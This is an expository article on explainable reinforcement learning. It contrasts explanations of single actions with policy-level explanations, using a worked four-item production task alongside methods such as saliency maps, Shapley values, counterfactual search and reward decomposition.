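# Explaining one decision or a whole policy of a reinforcement learning agent, and the questions each can answer

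## What can be explained about a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robots and time traffic lights. Many of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, a large numerical function whose workings nobody can read directly. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the behaviour of such agents understandable to people.

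Explanations of reinforcement learning agents come at two main scales. A single-decision explanation, which many authors call local, explains why the agent took one action in one situation. A policy-level, or global, explanation describes how the agent behaves across all the situations it can meet. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives the example of a taxi agent that generally drives well and then turns into a wall. A general description of the agent's driving does little to explain that action. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) considers a supervisor who must decide whether to trust the system at all. That supervisor needs to know what the agent will do next and how competent it is overall, which explanations of one state at a time do not show.

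### States, actions and values

Researchers usually state a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. A state here is a list of variables, called features, such as the speed of a car, the position of a passenger, or whether a part is in stock. At each time step, the agent picks an action in the current state, the environment moves to a next state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

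The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in every state. A deterministic policy has exactly one action for each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy has a probability for each action. Since the agent is after reward in the long run, the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of all rewards from time step t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1 they count in full.

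Two functions measure how well an agent can expect to do under a policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and follows the policy afterwards. For a deterministic policy, V(s) equals Q(s, π(s)). The gap between the Q-values of two actions in the same state measures how much the choice between them affects expected return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Most training methods estimate V or Q, so anyone explaining a trained agent generally has a value function to work with as well as the policy.

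### A production task with four items

Topin and Veloso tested their method on PrereqWorld, a family of small production tasks. One instance, small enough to solve by hand, has four items, and the agent can hold at most one of each. A state is a string of four bits, one for each item in order, so 0010 means the agent holds only item 3. The agent uses action a1 to try to make item 1, a2 to try to make item 2, and so on. Item 4 needs no ingredients. Making item 3 uses up item 4, and making item 1 or item 2 uses up both item 3 and item 4. If the agent lacks an ingredient, or already holds the item, the attempt changes nothing.

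The goal is item 1, and the eight of the sixteen states that contain it are terminal. The agent starts in one of the other eight, each with equal probability. Every step brings a reward of −1, except the step that finishes the task, which brings 0, and γ is 1. In the general version of the task, an ingredient may remain after it is used, but in this instance ingredients always disappear and no transition is random.

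| State | Items held | Optimal action | Next state | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | none | a4 | 0001 | −3 |
| 0001 | 4 | a3 | 0010 | −2 |
| 0010 | 3 | a4 | 0011 | −1 |
| 0011 | 3, 4 | a1 | 1000 (end) | 0 |
| 0100 | 2 | a4 | 0101 | −3 |
| 0101 | 2, 4 | a3 | 0110 | −2 |
| 0110 | 2, 3 | a4 | 0111 | −1 |
| 0111 | 2, 3, 4 | a1 | 1100 (end) | 0 |

The values can be calculated backwards from the end. In 0011 the agent has both ingredients for item 1, so it makes item 1 and stops at no cost, and V is 0. In 0010 it lacks only item 4. Making one costs 1 and leads to 0011, so V is −1 + 0 = −1. In 0001 it makes item 3, which costs 1, uses up item 4 and leads to 0010, so V is −1 − 1 = −2. In 0000 it must first make item 4, which costs 1 and leads to 0001, so V is −1 − 2 = −3. The full optimal sequence from 0000 is a4, a3, a4, a1. The agent makes item 4 twice because making item 3 uses up the first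 one. Item 2 isn't an ingredient of any item, so the lower half of the table repeats the upper half.

The Q-values in 0011 show how bad each mistake would be. Action a1 has a Q-value of 0. Actions a3 and a4 have a Q-value of −1 because the agent already holds those items, so the step is wasted. Action a2 has a Q-value of −1 − 3 = −4 because it consumes both ingredients and puts the agent in 0100, where it has to start the whole job over.

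### Why the network is not its own explanation

Anyone can read a policy table with eight rows, but the number of states doubles with each new item, and the largest instances in Topin and Veloso's experiments had 1,073,741,824 states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that a policy or its Q-values can't be stored exactly when the state space is large or continuous. Developers therefore train a function, most commonly a neural network, to approximate the table from a state's features.

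Such a network gives an action for any state, but Topin and Veloso complain that a person cannot get from it a plan or a set of rules that determine the action. In one sense, a policy is already a plan. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions that researchers on search algorithms call a policy a contingency plan, one that covers every situation that might come up. But a user can only consult this plan one state at a time. To find out what the agent will do three steps from now, the user also needs to know the transition function, or has to run the agent and watch. The network's weights can all be inspected, but they are numbers, not readable rules such as "if item 4 is missing, make it".

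In the production task, V(0000) = −3 means only that three more penalized steps lie ahead. The value function does not show which steps they are or what the agent will be holding between them.

### An action, a sequence or a policy

Someone watching the agent run from state 0000 to the end could ask about a single action, such as why it made item 4 in state 0010 when the goal is item 1. The features of that state contain the answer, since item 3 is present and item 4 is not. They could also ask about the sequence, such as why the agent made item 4 twice. That can't be explained from a single state, because the reason is what happened between the two occasions. Or they could ask about the policy, such as what the agent does in general and whether holding item 2 ever makes a difference. Answering that requires all eight states, four of which never occur in a run that starts from 0000.

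The largest recent review, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), covers more than 250 papers and divides the targets of explanation into single actions, sequences of actions and whole policies. Research is spread very unevenly across the three, and Saulières found only 13 works on sequences. In *BXRL* (2026), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues pooled three surveys and found a similar imbalance, with 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions and 11 on sequences. They also list two targets that are not about the agent's actions as such, the objective ("What is the agent optimizing?"), with 3 papers, and the learning process that produced the policy, with 17. They argue that a habit, meaning a pattern of action that recurs across many episodes, fits none of these five targets and should be a separate one.

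### Two other distinctions

Whether an explanation covers one decision or a whole policy does not depend on when it is made. An agent can be interpretable by construction, usually called intrinsic, for example because its developers restricted its policy to a short list of rules. Or the developers can train whatever works best and someone can explain it afterwards, which the literature calls post-hoc. A saliency map, an image that marks the regions with the most effect on the agent's output, is a post-hoc explanation of one action. Topin and Veloso's Abstract Policy Graph, a Markov chain whose nodes are groups of states, is also post-hoc but explains a whole policy.

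Whether a method needs access to the agent's internals is a separate question. A saliency map that uses gradients does, because it requires a backward pass through the network's layers. Other methods treat the agent as a black box. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that post-hoc methods usually work on any model, whereas intrinsic ones are tied to a particular kind. The gradient method is an exception, since it is post-hoc but depends on the agent's internals. Like the gradient method, Elashkin and Grumberg's method is post-hoc and explains one action, but it uses neither weights nor gradients. It feeds the policy slightly altered versions of the state and records which alterations change the action.

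Black-box access is stronger when someone can query the policy than when they only have recordings of its runs. In the production task, recordings of runs that start from 0000 contain only the states 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011. The agent never makes item 2, so the recordings contain no evidence about what it would do with one. Someone who can query the policy can enter 0110 and see that it returns a4.

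### How surveys divide the field

Puiutta and Veith classify explanations as local or global and as intrinsic or post-hoc, a scheme taken from explainable AI in general. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing and colleagues, 2022) argues that such schemes are inappropriate because they leave out entities specific to reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues shared this concern and proposed three categories of their own. Feature importance covers the immediate context of a single action. "Learning process and MDP" (Markov decision process) covers the training experiences, or the parts of the problem such as the reward, that led to the present behaviour. Policy level covers long-term behaviour. Saulières instead divides methods by what they explain, and treats timing and access as part of a second question, how they explain it.

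Two kinds of explanation show that the disagreement is about more than labels. The first, reward decomposition, splits an agent's expected return into one part for each type of reward. The second is a decision tree that imitates a trained agent.

| Survey | Main division | Reward decomposition | Decision tree fitted to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | local, global | global | both |
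| Milani and colleagues | feature importance, learning process and MDP, policy level | learning process and MDP | feature importance |
| Saulières | action, sequence, policy | action | policy |

No two of the three agree on either row. This disagreement also affects claims about where research is lacking. Milani and colleagues describe policy-level explanation as less studied and list nine works on it in their table of representative papers, while in Saulières's count it is by far the largest group. Much of the difference comes from how they classify works. In Saulières's count, 88 of the policy-level works produce an interpretable policy, such as a tree, a program or an equation, and Milani and colleagues would put most of these under feature importance.

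Saulières says the field has no consensus on a taxonomy, and two papers from 2026 describe different ones. *TREX* describes the local and global scheme as commonly used, while *SPOTting the Future* sorts methods into feature, state, dataset and model levels, following *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng et al., 2025). For comparing two methods, what each one produces is a better guide than the category its authors chose.

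### The decision tree as a borderline case

Decision trees are hard to place in these schemes because a tree can explain both a single action and a whole policy. The optimal policy of the production task fits into a tree with two questions. If the agent doesn't hold item 4, it makes item 4. If it holds item 4 but not item 3, it makes item 3. If it holds both, it makes item 1. One path through the tree gives the reason for one action, and the three paths together give the whole policy, including the fact that item 2 plays no part. Saulières classes trees as explanations of policies, reasoning that the interpretable policy is the main result and the explanation of any one action follows from it. Milani and colleagues treat a tree as a classifier, with the state as input and the action as label, so they place it with the explanations of actions. Both readings are sound for a tree this small.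 If a tree had thousands of branches, a person could still follow a single path but could hardly take in the whole policy.

If developers trained the tree directly, the tree is the agent's policy. If they fitted it to a neural network afterwards, then, as Milani and colleagues caution, the explanation describes the tree, which approximates the network, and its value depends on its fidelity, or how closely the tree matches what the agent does.

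Even a perfect tree shows only the agent's next action. The branch "make item 4" covers both 0000 and 0010, but after making the item, the agent has three more actions to take if it started in 0000 and one if it started in 0010. To know what the agent will do after its next action, a reader would have to work out where each action leads.

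## Why did the agent take this action in this state?

Explaining a single action takes less work than following everything the agent does afterwards. One approach, which Saulières calls feature importance, is to identify the features of the state that the choice depended on. Another, which he calls expected outcomes, is to compare what the agent could expect from that action and from the alternatives. He counts 54 works on the first approach and 31 on the second.

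In state 0010 of the production task, the agent holds only item 3 and takes action a4. Someone watching might ask why it makes item 4, and why it doesn't try to make item 1 straight away.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to find the features that matter is to change each one and see whether the action changes too.

| Change to state 0010 | New state | Action | V |
|---|---|---|---|
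| none | 0010 | a4 | −1 |
| add item 2 | 0110 | a4 | −1 |
| remove item 3 | 0000 | a4 | −3 |
| add item 4 | 0011 | a1 | 0 |

Only item 4 changes the action, so the agent makes item 4 because it doesn't have one. (Item 1 is not in the table because every state that contains it is terminal.) Without item 3, the agent would still take a4, but its expected return would fall from −1 to −3. A feature can therefore affect the agent's expected return a lot without changing its next action. Explanation methods differ in which of these two effects they measure, and the effects are easy to confuse.

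### Blurring parts of an image

This procedure is impractical for an agent that plays a video game from the screen, since its state is an image with thousands of pixels and no single pixel matters much. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small regions of the screen instead and measured how much the policy's output changed. They make the blurred frame as follows:

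Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

Iₜ is the frame at time t, A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M(i, j) is close to 1 at the point (i, j) and falls towards 0 around it, so the new frame has a soft blur near that point and the original pixels elsewhere. The saliency of the point is then

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

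π_u is the network's raw scores for the actions, which its last step turns into probabilities. I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the blur in the latest frame only. Greydanus and colleagues calculated S at every fifth pixel, enlarged the grid to the size of the screen and laid it over the game as a colour. They made a second map from the change in the network's estimate of V to show which regions affect the predicted return.

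Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because it removes information without adding much. A grey square over part of an image adds new edges and colours, which could raise an image classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. A blur over the ball in Pong only makes the ball's position less certain. Most earlier work on these agents used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradients are quick to compute, but the change they identify may not resemble anything that could appear on the screen. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods that share the basic procedure of Greydanus and colleagues. One covers patches of the image completely, and another, RISE, uses a set of random masks.

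The formula for S adds up the changes for all actions, so a region can score highly because blurring it affects the scores of actions that the agent would not have taken anyway. The formula also squares the changes, so the map does not show whether a region counted for or against the chosen action. This kind of saliency map shows where the policy's output is sensitive to the image, which only partly explains why the agent took this action.

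The paper's best-known example is an agent that beat Pong's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached the agent's paddle, the map marked little besides the paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

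The map alone doesn't support that conclusion. The blur affects only the latest frame, so the network's memory can still hold information about the ball from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues tested the memory separately by shrinking its values by 1%, which affected the policy most just before the ball hit the paddle. They warned that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Other researchers have since run experiments to test claims drawn from saliency maps.

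The evidence for the method is stronger when the answer is known in advance. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent would most probably take. They trained some agents with these hints and control agents with random values in the same pixels. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

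The maps also helped the researchers find a fault in agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps marked the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts, which only suggested where to look. They confirmed the problem by checking the game's rewards, where they found that the agent received a reward of zero rather than a penalty when a ghost caught it.

### Removing whole objects

A blurry patch of colour can be hard to interpret, so Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, worked with objects instead of pixels. Their program finds each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen until it matches. It then covers the object with the background colour, which gives a new state s_o, and calculates

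w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

If w is positive, the object raises the expected return of action a, and Iyer and colleagues call it a "good" object. If w is negative, the object lowers that return. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent moves right, and the object map marks Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to her right.

This method gives a misleading answer in the production task. The only object in state 0010 is item 3. The Q-value of a4 is −1 with item 3 and −3 without it, so w is +2 and the map marks item 3 as a good object. But item 3 has no influence on the choice, because removing it also lowers the Q-values of a1, a2 and a3 by 2, and a4 keeps the same lead over all of them. Item 4 does decide the action, but it can't appear on the map because the agent doesn't have one and the method can only cover up objects that are present.

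### Sharing out the credit between features

Testing one feature at a time also fails when either of two features would be enough to produce the action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a vehicle at a junction where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. The vehicle turns right if it sees the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles", and otherwise picks a side at random. When the sign shows both, the vehicle still turns right if someone hides either one, so testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters.

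Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, solve this problem by testing every combination. Beechey and colleagues treat the features of a state as the players, and the probability of the chosen action as the proceeds. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ π̃(C ∪ {i}) − π̃(C) ]

F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, and π̃(C) is the probability of the action when only the features in C are available to the agent. Equivalently, if the features are revealed one by one in a random order, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the action's probability when that feature is revealed. In the junction example, the probability of a right turn rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as either feature is revealed. Each feature comes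 first half of the time, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

Four conditions single out this way of dividing the credit:

- The contributions must add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Two features that always make the same difference must get the same score.
- A feature that never makes a difference must get zero.
- If an agent follows one policy with some probability and another policy the rest of the time, each feature's score must be the same weighted average of its scores under the two policies.

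Beechey and colleagues prove that only Shapley values meet all four. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same definition for explanations of behaviour.

The proof leaves open how to define π̃(C). A policy gives an action for a complete state, so π̃(C) needs a rule for what the agent would do when only some features are known. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action probabilities over all the states that the agent visits under its policy and that match the known features, giving more weight to states it visits more often. They show that this average is as close as possible to the original policy, as measured by mean squared error.

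In the production task, the agent spends 40% of its steps in states without item 4, so the probability of a4 is 0.4 before we know which items it holds. In state 0010 the probability is 1, and the difference of 0.6 is divided among the items. Item 4 gets about 0.586, item 3 gets about 0.014, and items 1 and 2 get nothing. Item 3 never affects whether the agent takes a4, but it gets a small share because holding item 3 is correlated with lacking item 4. The agent lacks item 4 in three out of seven (about 43%) of the steps in which it holds item 3, so learning that it holds item 3 makes a4 slightly more likely.

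The alternative is to fill in the unknown features at random, as if they were independent of the known ones. Item 3 would then get zero and item 4 the full 0.6. Some researchers prefer this version because a feature that the policy never uses always scores zero, but it can give the policy combinations of features that never occur together. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the version that respects correlations. A reader has to know which version produced a score, because a small positive number may mean only that the feature is correlated with another one that matters. The number of combinations doubles with each new feature, so for larger problems people estimate the scores by sampling.

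A high score does not mean that a feature helps the agent do well. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes an agent at a junction where both routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign rightly gets a large share of the credit for the left turn, but it contributes nothing to the agent's performance.

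Calculating Shapley values for the value function instead does not help either. In a small grid where the best action is north in every square, the vertical coordinate gets a score of −0.5 in one of the lower squares because that square is further from the goal than average. The score correctly describes the coordinate's contribution to the predicted return, but knowing the coordinate would not change the action in any square. Similarly, item 3 in state 0010 raises the prediction without changing the action.

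### The smallest change that changes the action

A counterfactual state is a state close to the original in which the agent takes another action. Unlike a list of scores, it shows what the agent would have done in a different situation. Saulières found only five works that explain actions this way, three of which use generative adversarial networks, neural networks that learn to produce realistic images. These images can be unconvincing. In one example for Ms. Pac-Man, a network that had to produce a state in which the agent moves left instead of right produced a maze without Ms. Pac-Man in it.

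Elashkin and Grumberg avoid this problem in STACHE by searching through real combinations of features. Their method works for deterministic policies in environments with discrete states. The user first describes the state as a list of variables and marks each one as numerical, such as a coordinate, or categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + (number of categorical variables that differ)

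where the sum runs over the numerical variables. The search starts from the state in question and moves outwards to states at distance 1, then to their neighbours, and so on. If the policy gives the same action in a new state, the search adds that state to the "robustness region" and continues from there. If the action differs, the search records the state as a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction. The closest counterfactuals are the minimal ones. The search can't miss them, because every state closer than the nearest counterfactual has the original action and so belongs to the region.

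In the production task, the distance between two states is the number of items that differ. The robustness region of state 0010 is 0000, 0010, 0100 and 0110, which are all the states without item 4. The minimal counterfactual is 0011. The region shows how robust the choice of a4 is, and the counterfactual shows the smallest change to the state that would change that choice.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. They compared an agent before, halfway through and after training. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick the passenger up. The untrained agent drives north into a wall, and its robustness region has nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained agents both pick up the passenger, and each has a region of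 three states that differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square or moving the passenger changes the action, as it should.

In another state, the taxi still has to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent wrongly goes north, and every small change to the state changes its action, so its region contains only that state. The fully trained agent goes south, and its region has 125 states. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that with training, the regions shrink for actions that require precision and grow for general navigation. The two states fit this conclusion, but they are only one example of each kind.

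They also looked at an agent in MiniGrid, where the task is to walk to a goal square in a small empty room. In one state the agent moves forward, and its region has 16 states. In another it also moves forward, but the region has only two, and moving the agent up one cell makes it turn instead. They call this brittle. But they read a region of three states for the pickup in Taxi as a sign that the agent had learned exactly when the action works. So the size of a region isn't enough to tell whether a decision is sound. A person has to look at which changes alter the action and judge whether they should.

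Because STACHE queries the policy itself rather than a substitute model, it describes the policy's choices exactly. But the result depends on the user's list of variables, and the search can pass through states that the agent could never reach. For large regions, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals. This search doesn't map the whole region, so it still shows what would change the action but shows less about how robust the action is.

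### Why not another action?

Adding item 4 to state 0010 makes the agent take a1, but this doesn't explain what would be wrong with taking a1 now. The Q-values are more useful for that. Action a4, which the policy takes, has a Q-value of −1, while a1 has a Q-value of −2. Because the agent lacks an ingredient, a1 would give a reward of −1 and leave the agent in state 0010, where V is −1, so taking it now would waste exactly one step.

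Comparing Q-values in this way also shows how much a choice matters, which a saliency map or a counterfactual state does not. The worst mistake sets the agent back one step in state 0010 and four steps in 0011. A trained network's Q-values are only estimates, though. If they are wrong, they still explain why the agent preferred one action, but they don't show what would have happened.

We can make the same comparison using outcomes that are easier to understand than Q-values. Saulières describes a method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew in which the agent records, for each state, the probability of reaching the goal and the number of steps it takes. In state 0010, the agent is certain to reach the goal whichever action it takes first, but it needs two steps if it starts with a4 and three if it starts with a1.

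### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

Actions a1, a2 and a3 all have a Q-value of −2 in state 0010, and nothing in the number shows why. The problem gets worse when an agent has several goals, such as driving fast and driving safely, because the Q-value adds them all together. Reward decomposition keeps them apart. The developers write the reward as a sum of types c, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each:

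Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from rewards of type c alone. The agent still picks the action with the highest total. Researchers first used this design to make learning more efficient, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain decisions.

In the production task, for example, suppose the developers split the −1 for each step into a penalty for failed attempts and a penalty for making any item other than item 1.

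| State | Action | Failed attempts | Items made | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | a4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0010 | a1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0011 | a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0011 | a3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0011 | a2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

To compare two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract their Q-values type by type. In state 0010, a4 is better than a1 by 1 for failed attempts and equal for items made, so the whole difference is that a1 would fail. In state 0011, a2 is worse than a1 by 4, entirely because of the items made, since the attempt would succeed. When there are many types, they give a "minimal sufficient explanation", which includes only as many types as are needed to account for the preference.

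In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used the method in a study of how well people understand agents. They trained agents to drive on a simulated highway, with separate rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. For each action, a bar chart shows how much of each reward the agent expects. They also trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, where the reward values alone would have been misleading. A normal pill is worth 1 and a ghost up to 160, but an agent with no extra weights on the rewards focuses on pills because the maze has so many. The separate Q-values account for this because they reflect how much of each reward the agent can expect to collect.

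Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition is more faithful than a saliency map because the agent uses the separate Q-values to choose its action, whereas a saliency map comes from an analysis after training. This holds only if all the Q-values are computed for the same future behavior. If each is computed as though the agent will later maximize only that type of reward, they no longer add up to the return of the policy the agent follows.

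The developers also have to choose the types before training, and the explanation can use only those types. In state 0010, a1 fails because item 4 is missing and a3 fails because the agent already has item 3, but both count as failed attempts and get identical scores. Septon and colleagues found that their highway agents learned about as well with the split as without it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value function together, and uses the separate estimates to find out why training goes wrong.

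### The future inside a Q-value

Explanations based on Q-values account for future rewards, but a Q-value, like V, does not show when those rewards arrive or what happens in between. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, identify this loss of timing as a key obstacle to interpreting value functions, and explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected after it. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* splits the expected reward by time step to estimate when the agent expects a reward and how large it will be. Agents trained on Atari games needed only some retraining to provide these estimates, with little effect on their performance.

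In state 0010, splitting the Q-values by time step gives −1, 0 for a4 and −1, −1, 0 for a1. Someone who sees these numbers can tell that the task would take one step longer after a1, but not that the agent would try to make item 1, fail, and then make item 4.

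## Do explanations of single decisions add up to an account of the policy?

An explanation of one action can be correct and still leave out what the agent will do next. In the production task, for example, the agent takes a4 both in state 0000, where it holds nothing, and in state 0010, where it holds item 3. Changing the items one at a time shows that only item 4 affects the choice in each state. Both decisions therefore have the same explanation, which is that the agent makes item 4 because it doesn't have one.

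| State | Action | Only item that affects the action | Actions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | a4 | item 4 | a3, a4, a1 |
| 0010 | a4 | item 4 | a1 |

Item 3 doesn't affect the action in either state, but it determines what the agent does next. If the agent holds item 3, it can make item 1 right after a4. Otherwise, it first has to make item 3 and then a second item 4.

Shapley values barely distinguish the two decisions either. The scores are identical in both states if we treat the items as independent. If we account for the correlations between items, item 4 gets 0.633 in state 0000 and 0.586 in state 0010, and item 3 gets −0.033 and 0.014. These small differences come from the correlation between the two items, not from the next action.

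The closest counterfactual states do differ. The closest to 0000 is 0001, where the agent takes a3, and the closest to 0010 is 0011, where it takes a1. These are also the agent's next actions, but only because a4 moves the agent from each state to its closest counterfactual. From 0001, the agent instead moves to 0010, although the closest counterfactuals are 0000 and 0011.

Topin and Veloso object to explanations of single states because they leave out expected future actions. But someone who had correct explanations for all eight states could work out the three rules of the decision tree, and so would know which action the agent takes in every state. They would still need the transition function to predict a sequence of actions.

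### From a saliency map to a claim about the agent

In a large environment nobody reads an explanation for every state, so researchers look at saliency maps for some frames of a game and infer what the agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how well the maps support these inferences. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence, all in 11 of the papers. Every claim treats the marked region as something the agent focuses on, and 40 of them (87%) also propose an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three come with further experimental evidence.

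One of those three is about an agent in Ms. Pac-Man that seemed, from the maps, to have memorised positions. Annasamy and Sycara put an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent left it there. They also turned a formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third is about Seaquest, a submarine game. Rupprecht and colleagues generated images suggesting that the agent had not learned that it needed to surface when oxygen was low. When they ran the agent several times, it mostly died of suffocation.

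Atrey and colleagues list the other 43 claims as untested, including Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent. Some claims would be hard to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent sees a diver in Seaquest but mistakes it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state separately which objects the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result.

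### Moving the objects instead of blurring the pixels

A saliency method that blurs or covers part of the screen produces an image the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues argue that such changes are a poor test of claims about tunnels or enemies. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit, to move objects and have the game draw the new frames. They reasoned that if an agent has learned to recognise an object, the saliency map should mark that object wherever it is. They trained agents of one type on two games and made maps using gradients, blurring and object removal.

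In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and an agent can open a tunnel through the wall to reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps marked the tunnel strongly. To test whether this meant the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and the paddle to the left, but the original pattern did not return. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location. The strong marking in the original frame is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general.

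In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to follow a learned route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways. They reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers at intervals, kept it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 time steps, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important to the agent, but they looked much the same whether the agent did well or badly.

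Another hypothesis about Amidar was that the maps marked enemies more strongly when they came close, because the agent had learned to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the object-based maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, distance had no significant effect on saliency in these maps. In the blur-based maps, closer enemies were slightly more salient in the recorded frames, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After they moved the enemies, the effect was significant for only one of the five enemies.

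Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not reliable enough to explain behaviour without other evidence. Their experiments support this, but cover only two deterministic games and agents without memory. The Breakout and enemy tests also measured saliency rather than behaviour. An agent could send the ball towards the tunnel or keep away from enemies without the saliency map showing it, so these tests don't show whether the agent did either.

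### Contribution to an action and contribution to performance

A feature can affect an agent's action without affecting its performance. For example, a road sign may influence which way the agent turns at a junction where both routes are equally short. Beechey and colleagues built their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), partly around this difference. Even a feature that makes the best action more likely can help performance less than that suggests. In one square of a small grid, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to performance because the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst action more likely.

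To measure a feature's contribution to performance in state s, they hide features from the agent whenever it is in s and leave its policy unchanged everywhere else. The value of a set of known features C is then an expected return:

v_local(C) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], where the agent follows π̃(C) in s and π in all other states

As in the previous section, π̃(C) is the policy's average behaviour over the visited states that match the known features. The Shapley formula then divides the change in return among the features.

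The follow-up by Beechey and colleagues works through a grid of five squares, where each action gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10. The agent should go east in one corner and north everywhere else. In that corner, its expected return is 0 if it observes neither coordinate, 4 if it observes only the vertical one, and 6 if it observes the horizontal one or both. The horizontal coordinate therefore gets a score of 4 and the vertical one a score of 2. In the next square, the vertical coordinate gets a negative score, because observing it alone makes the agent more likely to go east by mistake.

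The follow-up also separates contributions to performance from contributions to a prediction of the return. When an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, every game is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square contributes to it. But if the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent has to see them to block the third, so those two squares get the highest scores for performance.

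These scores still concern one state. To find what a feature contributes to performance more broadly, Beechey and colleagues hide it in every state:

v_global(C) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], where the agent follows π̃(C) in every state

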